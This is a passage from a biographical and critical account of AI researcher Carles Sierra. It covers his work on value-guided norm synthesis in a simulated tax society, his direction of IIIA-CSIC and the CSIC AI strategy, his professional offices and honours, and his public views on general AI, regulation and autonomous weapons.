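The model scores norms that someone has already written. Sierra and colleagues listed how to find the best norms among their open questions, and Nieves Montes took this up in a doctorate supervised by Sierra and Osman. Her thesis, *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, 2023), argues for using norms to promote values.

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) simulated a society of 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100. In each round the agents pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5 per cent and then goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The society has four norms with twelve adjustable numbers: a tax rate for each of five wealth groups, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the fine.

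The two researchers dropped the average over steps and scored only the final state. Equality is 1 − 2 × the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. Fairness is 1 if all the evaders end up in the poorest fifth of society and −1 if none do.

A genetic algorithm then searched for good settings. It started with 100 random sets of norms and scored each one on 500 simulated runs of ten rounds. It compared sets in pairs, chose the better one of each pair as a parent, and blended the parents' numbers into new sets. The five best sets passed unchanged into the next generation. The 2022 article added two searches, one that maximised the product of equality and fairness and one that maximised the lower of the two scores.

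| Norms chosen for | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| No rules at all | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Equality × fairness | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Highest minimum | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The norms for equality tax everyone at similar rates, between 20 and 35 per cent, and share out the fund roughly evenly. Montes and Sierra also used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team, to calculate how much each norm contributes. Taxation accounted for 0.50 of the 0.61 improvement in equality, and the other three norms contributed little. For fairness, catching evaders, fining them and redistributing the fund each contributed between 0.4 and 0.5, and taxation only 0.19.

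The norms for equality raised the society's fairness score from −0.59 with no rules to −0.28, though norms designed for fairness raised it much more. The score with no rules is so low because about a fifth of the evaders are in the poorest fifth by chance. Montes and Sierra nonetheless describe equality and fairness as very incompatible under the norms for equality, because of the −0.28 score. They call their results "optimal", but better settings for either value may exist, since the search was set to stop once a candidate passed 0.9.

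### Objections and later work

All of this depends on who defines the value, and Montes and Sierra leave that to the system's designer. Their own definition of fairness shows the risk. The norms that score 0.93 tax the two richest groups at 72 and 66 per cent, because undetected evaders tend to be there, but this also leaves many honest agents poorer, which few people would call fair. They answer that the designer should use the analysis to spot such effects, revise the definition and search again. This is reasonable for a tax authority with a simulator, but it gives the agents who live under the norms no say in what fairness means. The original model at least attached values to individuals, though it left open how to combine them.

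Osman and d'Inverno (2024) wrote in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values. They offered one that draws on social psychology.

Combining values raises a further difficulty, because the outcome can depend on whether values or individuals are combined first. Averaging people's preferences avoids this. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), in *Multi-Value Alignment in NorMAS*, objected that earlier work aligned norms with one value at a time and ignored differences between agents. They searched for norms that serve several values at once, in tax scenarios with two and five values. Montes and Sierra had by then published their compromise settings, which partly answers the first objection. The second still applies to Montes and Sierra's tax society, where agents differ in wealth and honesty but have no values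 of their own.

It is less clear whether the method carries over to agents that learn. The evaders in the simulation evade in every round, whatever the fine. An evader that learned might keep its wealth just low enough to stay in the group taxed at 1 per cent, and norms tuned to the old behaviour might no longer work well. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason, but they did not test this. Their approach, like the Fishmarket, requires no access to the inside of an agent, which is an advantage when the agents are other companies' trained models. The designer still needs a simulation that predicts how those models will behave, and Barez and Torr noted that their own version of the formalism had not been tested empirically.

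Other researchers have used the formal model as a starting point. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) singles it out as an exception in a field where researchers often assume that a norm promotes a value without working out how. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) cites work by Montes, Osman and Sierra, and a proposal by Noriega and others to address value alignment through online institutions.

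The tax studies hold values fixed and adjust only the norms. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) observe that both change as members come and go. They define equilibrium as a fit between a society's norms and its members' values, and they describe the problems of detecting and correcting a mismatch. One remedy is to refine the norms, as Montes and Sierra do. The other is to influence the members' values, which makes it even more important who is in charge of the system.

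## Directing the IIIA, offices, honours and public views

Sierra became director of the IIIA while this work on values was under way. He was still vice-director when he won the annual research award in the agents field in 2019, according to IIIA-CSIC's announcement. The Fundació Bofill, a Catalan education foundation, says he became director that same year. He still held the post in July 2026, according to IIIA-CSIC's page about him.

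### Running a CSIC institute

Candidates to direct a CSIC institute must write a plan for it. *Proyecto de dirección* (Martin Gago, 2026) is one such plan, for the materials science institute in Madrid. Candidates there had to start from the existing strategic plans of CSIC and the institute, update the analysis, and set out the main challenges, intended results, proposed actions and resources needed. A director therefore works within plans that largely exist already. Each European project at the IIIA also has its own principal investigator, so Sierra is only partly responsible for the institute's record since 2019.

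Some of the larger projects began before he took over. LOGISTAR, on real-time planning for logistics, started in June 2018, and AI4EU, which built a shared European platform for AI, started in January 2019. Colleagues led the IIIA's part in both. Sierra led its part in NL4XAI, a training network on systems that explain themselves in ordinary language, which began in October 2019. From June 2020 he also led its part in TAILOR, which sought trustworthy AI by combining machine learning with reasoning and optimisation. TAILOR suited the institute, which had worked on logic for 35 years. EurAI's *Distinguished Service Award 2025* also credits him with coordinating VALAWAI, a project on values in AI under the EU's Horizon Europe programme.

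IIIA-CSIC now divides its research among three groups. One works on learning from data and experience, another on systems that combine people and programs, and the third on reasoning, optimisation and swarm intelligence. Play & Sing, one of its featured projects, uses singing and playing instruments to help the brain recover.

In his 2022 CV, Sierra writes that his main area of application has moved to education. The move began well before he became director. From 2012 to 2015 he led the IIIA's part in PRAISE, a European project on analysing practice and performance in education, and was also a visiting research fellow at Goldsmiths in London. Two programs from around that time are Collective Assessment, which lets a group assess work together, and PeerFlow, a web application for creating lesson plans in which students learn from one another. A later program, Synergetic Team Composition,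 forms teams, a task that both teachers and personnel managers face.

The European Union included PeerFlow in its Innovation Radar, a list of promising results from research it funds. Up to 2022, the work on education had produced research and prototypes, but the CV records no transfer of any of the three programs to an outside user. It does name hospitals and a manufacturer as users of the expert systems of thirty years earlier. Sierra also took part in practical courses on AI and robotics at a secondary school in 2013 and 2015, and in 2016 he spoke to 150 pupils in Malgrat de Mar about how to become a good researcher.

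### AIHUB and the CSIC strategy

In 2021 CSIC set up AIHUB, a network led by the IIIA that links CSIC's AI researchers across institutes. CSIC's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) counts more than 500 researchers in it, from over 100 groups at 53 centres. Its core consists of institutes that work mainly on AI, such as the IIIA and the robotics institutes. Other groups use AI to design drugs, identify galaxies or work out who wrote a text. AIHUB also gave rise to ALLIES, a postdoctoral programme coordinated by Sierra that is to bring 17 researchers to CSIC over three years with European funding.

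The strategy covers 2025 to 2030. Sierra coordinated an internal AIHUB report that compared AI research at CSIC and in Spain with the plans of other institutions, and CSIC says this report laid the foundations for the strategy. José María Martell, the vice-president for research, and his adviser Peter Klatt coordinated the final document, with Sierra as one of four named contributors. His influence is therefore clearest in the assessment that preceded the strategy. Because the report is internal, outsiders can't tell how many of its proposals the strategy adopted.

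Part of the diagnosis comes from a 2024 consultation of all CSIC staff, which more than 5,000 people answered. About half had used AI tools at work, and 63 per cent could think of tasks in which AI would be useful. Yet 76 per cent rated their own knowledge of AI as low or very low, and 85 per cent wanted information suited to their level. Most of CSIC's more than 17,000 staff didn't answer, and people interested in AI were probably the most likely to answer, so the true level of knowledge may be lower still. CSIC published the figures two years after the consultation, so they may also be out of date.

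CSIC openly acknowledges that its groups and institutes tend to work on AI separately, that it has too few people and computers for frontier research, and that it lacks good ways of getting its AI work to market. It plans nineteen lines of action in response. One aim is to develop its own generative AI tools, partly to keep scientific data confidential. It also believes its decades of data could be used to build language models that serve research in Spanish and Spain's other official languages.

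A research council that is short of computers will struggle to match what the large companies offer. The best reasons for trying anyway are confidentiality and the smaller languages, since a commercial supplier has less incentive to protect either. CSIC used generative AI to help draft the strategy, and people checked the result.

### Conferences, a journal and two associations

Sierra had held offices in the profession for two decades before he became director. The main ones, from his CV and EurAI's records, are these:

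| Years | Office |
|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | President, Catalan Association for Artificial Intelligence |
| 2000 | General chair, Autonomous Agents conference, Barcelona |
| 2003 | General chair, first European Workshop on Multi-Agent Systems, Oxford |
| 2004 | Programme chair, AAMAS, New York |
| 2009 | General chair, AAMAS, Budapest |
| 2011 | Local chair, IJCAI, Barcelona |
| 2014–2019 | Editor-in-chief, *Journal of Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* |
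| 2017 | Programme chair, IJCAI, Melbourne |
| 2020–2024 | President, EurAI |

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, so the programme chair, who organises the reviewing and decides which papers are accepted, has real power. Sierra was programme chair for the agents community's conference in 2004 and for IJCAI, which covers all of artificial intelligence, in 2017. In 2018 he also ran the AAMAS track for "blue sky" papers, which present speculative ideas that may not have results yet.

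Sierra became editor-in-chief of the main journal on agents in 2014. That October he gave a talk in Madrid promoting "liquid publications", an alternative to traditional journals like his own, as a sustainable way to spread and evaluate science. He had led the IIIA's part in LiquidPub, a European project on moving scientific publishing to the web, from 2008 to 2011. In 2008 and 2009 he was also a member of the national commission that evaluates the research of Spanish academics.

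Published profiles of Sierra don't always match his CV. Revista IDEES describes him as both director of the IIIA and chief editor of the journal, but the CV says the editorship ended in 2019. The profile also credits him with more than forty EU projects, while the CV gives "more than 20". The Fundació Bofill lists him as an adjunct professor at the University of Technology, Sydney, a post that ended in 2014. The CV is also inconsistent about his time as treasurer of the Catalan association, giving eight years in one place and ten, from 2002 to 2012, in another.

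EurAI brings together Europe's national AI societies. In September 2020, its general assembly elected the board that Sierra headed, according to EurAI's *Board Composition*. He succeeded Barry O'Sullivan of Ireland as president and served until 2024. The current president is Holger Hoos, according to EurAI's current list. In May 2021, during Sierra's first year, EurAI and four other organisations founded ADRA, which PAL Robotics, a Barcelona robot maker, describes as the private side of a European partnership. ADRA jointly represented researchers and companies in AI, data and robotics in dealings with the European Commission.

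### Honours

EurAI, then called ECCAI, made Sierra a fellow in 2005. In 2019 he received the ACM/SIGAI Autonomous Agents Research Award, which goes each year to one person whose work is setting the direction of the field and includes 1,000 dollars. The selection committee cited his research on negotiation and argumentation, trust and reputation, and artificial social systems. It described his subject as how agents should interact and with whom, and how to design the frameworks in which they do so. It also mentioned his service as a conference chair and editor.

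EurAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2025 for contributions over nearly four decades. He had only recently stepped down as EurAI's president, so the award is better evidence of his colleagues' gratitude than of any outside judgement. The 2019 award and the 2024 prize for the paper on decision functions are more informative about his research, as are several smaller prizes. ISLANDER, the editor for electronic institutions, won the prototype prize at the first AAMAS in 2002. A paper on reusing past plays in robot soccer won a prize at a European conference in 2006, and one on trust and virtual currencies in the sharing economy won at another conference in 2015.

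### General AI and the ability to reason

Around the end of 2019 Sierra helped edit an issue of Revista IDEES on artificial intelligence. In its editorial, *AI*, López de Mántaras, Sierra and Almeda wrote that we are "really, really, far away" from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. Their main reason was that such a system would need common sense, and nobody knew how to supply it. One contributor, Miquel Casas, had argued that general AI might lead to a superintelligence, and wanted an international project to stop any one company or country from monopolising it. The editors called the hypotheses behind this "extremely unlikely", though not impossible. They also acknowledged that AI experts had given survey answers ranging from "within the next ten years" to "never".

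That estimate now looks less plausible. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said in 2023 that he used to think such systems were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His opinion is much stronger evidence against the sceptics than a futurist's would be, because he shared their view until he saw what large language models could do.

Sierra returned to the subject after the European Parliament had passed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, writing in *Reflexiones sobre los Sistemas Actuales de Inteligencia Artificial* that current systems "fundamentally lack the ability to reason". He gave the example of a marathon runner in tenth place who is overtaken by Bob at kilometre 41, which puts Bob in tenth place. He argued that people see this at once because they picture the race, while a language model does not and may get it wrong. He added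 that the models have no memory of past events, that they invent references, and that their knowledge is expensive to update.

This is out of date as a claim about what the systems can do. Language models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Sierra could still argue that they do so without a mental model of the situation, but that is a claim about what goes on inside them, and the marathon puzzle can't settle it because it only tests answers. If a wrong answer is evidence that the model has no picture of the race, then a long run of right answers must be evidence that it has one.

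Sierra cites Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as agreeing that today's methods have limits they can't overcome without formal reasoning, planning and models of situations. That description fits LeCun's views best. Hinton has argued that large language models do understand what they are saying. Hinton and Bengio also signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sierra's essay covers the dangers of disinformation, bias, careless use and military use, but not extinction. Neither the essay nor the earlier editorial takes a position on pausing AI development.

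In October 2024 Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Science Media Centre Spain's *Nobel Prize in Physics for Hinton and Hopfield* (2024) collected experts' reactions. Sierra's was four sentences long and only described what the two men had done. Víctor Etxebarria, an engineer at the University of the Basque Country, thought the work had little to do with physics and that the committee had followed fashion. López de Mántaras, Sierra's old supervisor, called it unfair to leave out Terry Sejnowski, who had developed the Boltzmann machine with Hinton.

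### Neutral machines and a social contract

In the same essay Sierra calls AI systems morally neutral. He writes that they don't understand what their actions imply, and that the trouble comes from people who misuse them, as when Cambridge Analytica used AI to manipulate voters. But a system can also do harm that nobody intended, as in his own example of ChatGPT accusing a professor of sexual harassment and citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Sierra rightly treats this as a systemic fault, since the models work with probability and not truth, but that means it wasn't misuse. He is right to call the systems neutral if he means only that they have no moral understanding, but their neutrality doesn't explain where the harm comes from.

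Sierra objects to letting a few engineers, far removed from the people who will use these systems, decide how they behave. He illustrates the danger with a well-known dilemma in which a nurse could kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five who are dying. Most people reject this, but studies have found that many psychopaths would do it without remorse. He argues that individuals who design the systems build their own moral values into them, so communities should decide instead. He proposes a social contract that sets out which rights people give up to technology and what they get in return.

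This partly answers the complaint that his formal model of value alignment leaves the definition of a value to the designer. But communities can be wrong too, and a majority may vote away the rights of a minority. Communities can also disagree with one another about a product that a single company sells to all of them. It is a pity that the essay doesn't explain how a community would negotiate such a contract or what would happen if the company refused to sign, since Sierra has spent much of his career studying how parties with different interests reach agreements and keep them.

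### Certification, regulation and weapons

On 26 April 2022, Sierra gave an online lecture for the Vienna University of Technology. In the abstract, published in TU Wien DIGHUM's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he called responsible autonomy the main challenge for AI research and wrote that only ethical certification and transparency could calm public fears. He also predicted that thousands of AI systems would interact with one another and with many people, so that "AI will necessarily be multiagent". This prediction has held up well, as companies now run AI agents in large teams.

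Sierra acknowledged that the prediction makes certification harder. Systems with many interacting parts are difficult to predict, so a certificate for one agent guarantees little about what a thousand of them will do together. A certificate might also calm people's fears without making anything safer. He answered that the tools of multi-agent research, properly combined, offer a way forward. In an electronic institution, for example, an inspector can check the rules instead of every agent. This is promising for a market or a hospital, where someone controls entry, but much less so for the open internet.

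Sierra has become more definite about regulation over time. In the 2019 editorial he only called for a calm debate about whether AI needed regulating. By the time of the essay he thought ethical oversight and regulation were necessary, but complained that laws take years while technology keeps moving. His IIIA colleague Pompeu Casanovas rejects the choice between regulation and innovation in *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación* (Casanovas, 2025), a talk at an AIHUB summer school in Zaragoza, and looks for regulation through responsible use in research and education. Opponents of regulation usually argue that it holds back innovation, and that Europe in particular can't let this happen. Sierra's own objection is more practical. He notes that the AI Act makes a system disclose that it is an AI, but that this doesn't stop anyone from copying its text and passing it off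 as their own.

Teachers already face this problem with their students' work, and Sierra mentions a proposal from researchers that the companies should develop tools, much like a watermark, to identify generated text. The Act similarly requires providers to mark generated content in a form that machines can detect. It is doubtful that this will help teachers, because students can often remove a watermark by rewriting the text. Sierra is not against AI in the classroom, and gave talks in Spain in 2019 and Uruguay in 2022 on what it could do for education.

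He has been firmest about weapons. The 2019 editorial backed a ban on autonomous lethal weapons, and its three signatories wrote that they "completely agree" that it is morally unacceptable to let a machine decide who lives. The best-known argument against a ban is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's, that a machine without fear or anger might one day obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. If so, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The signatories' objection would still stand, because they oppose letting a machine make the decision at all, however well it does so. In the later essay, Sierra asks whether humans or machines should control military systems and leaves the question open.
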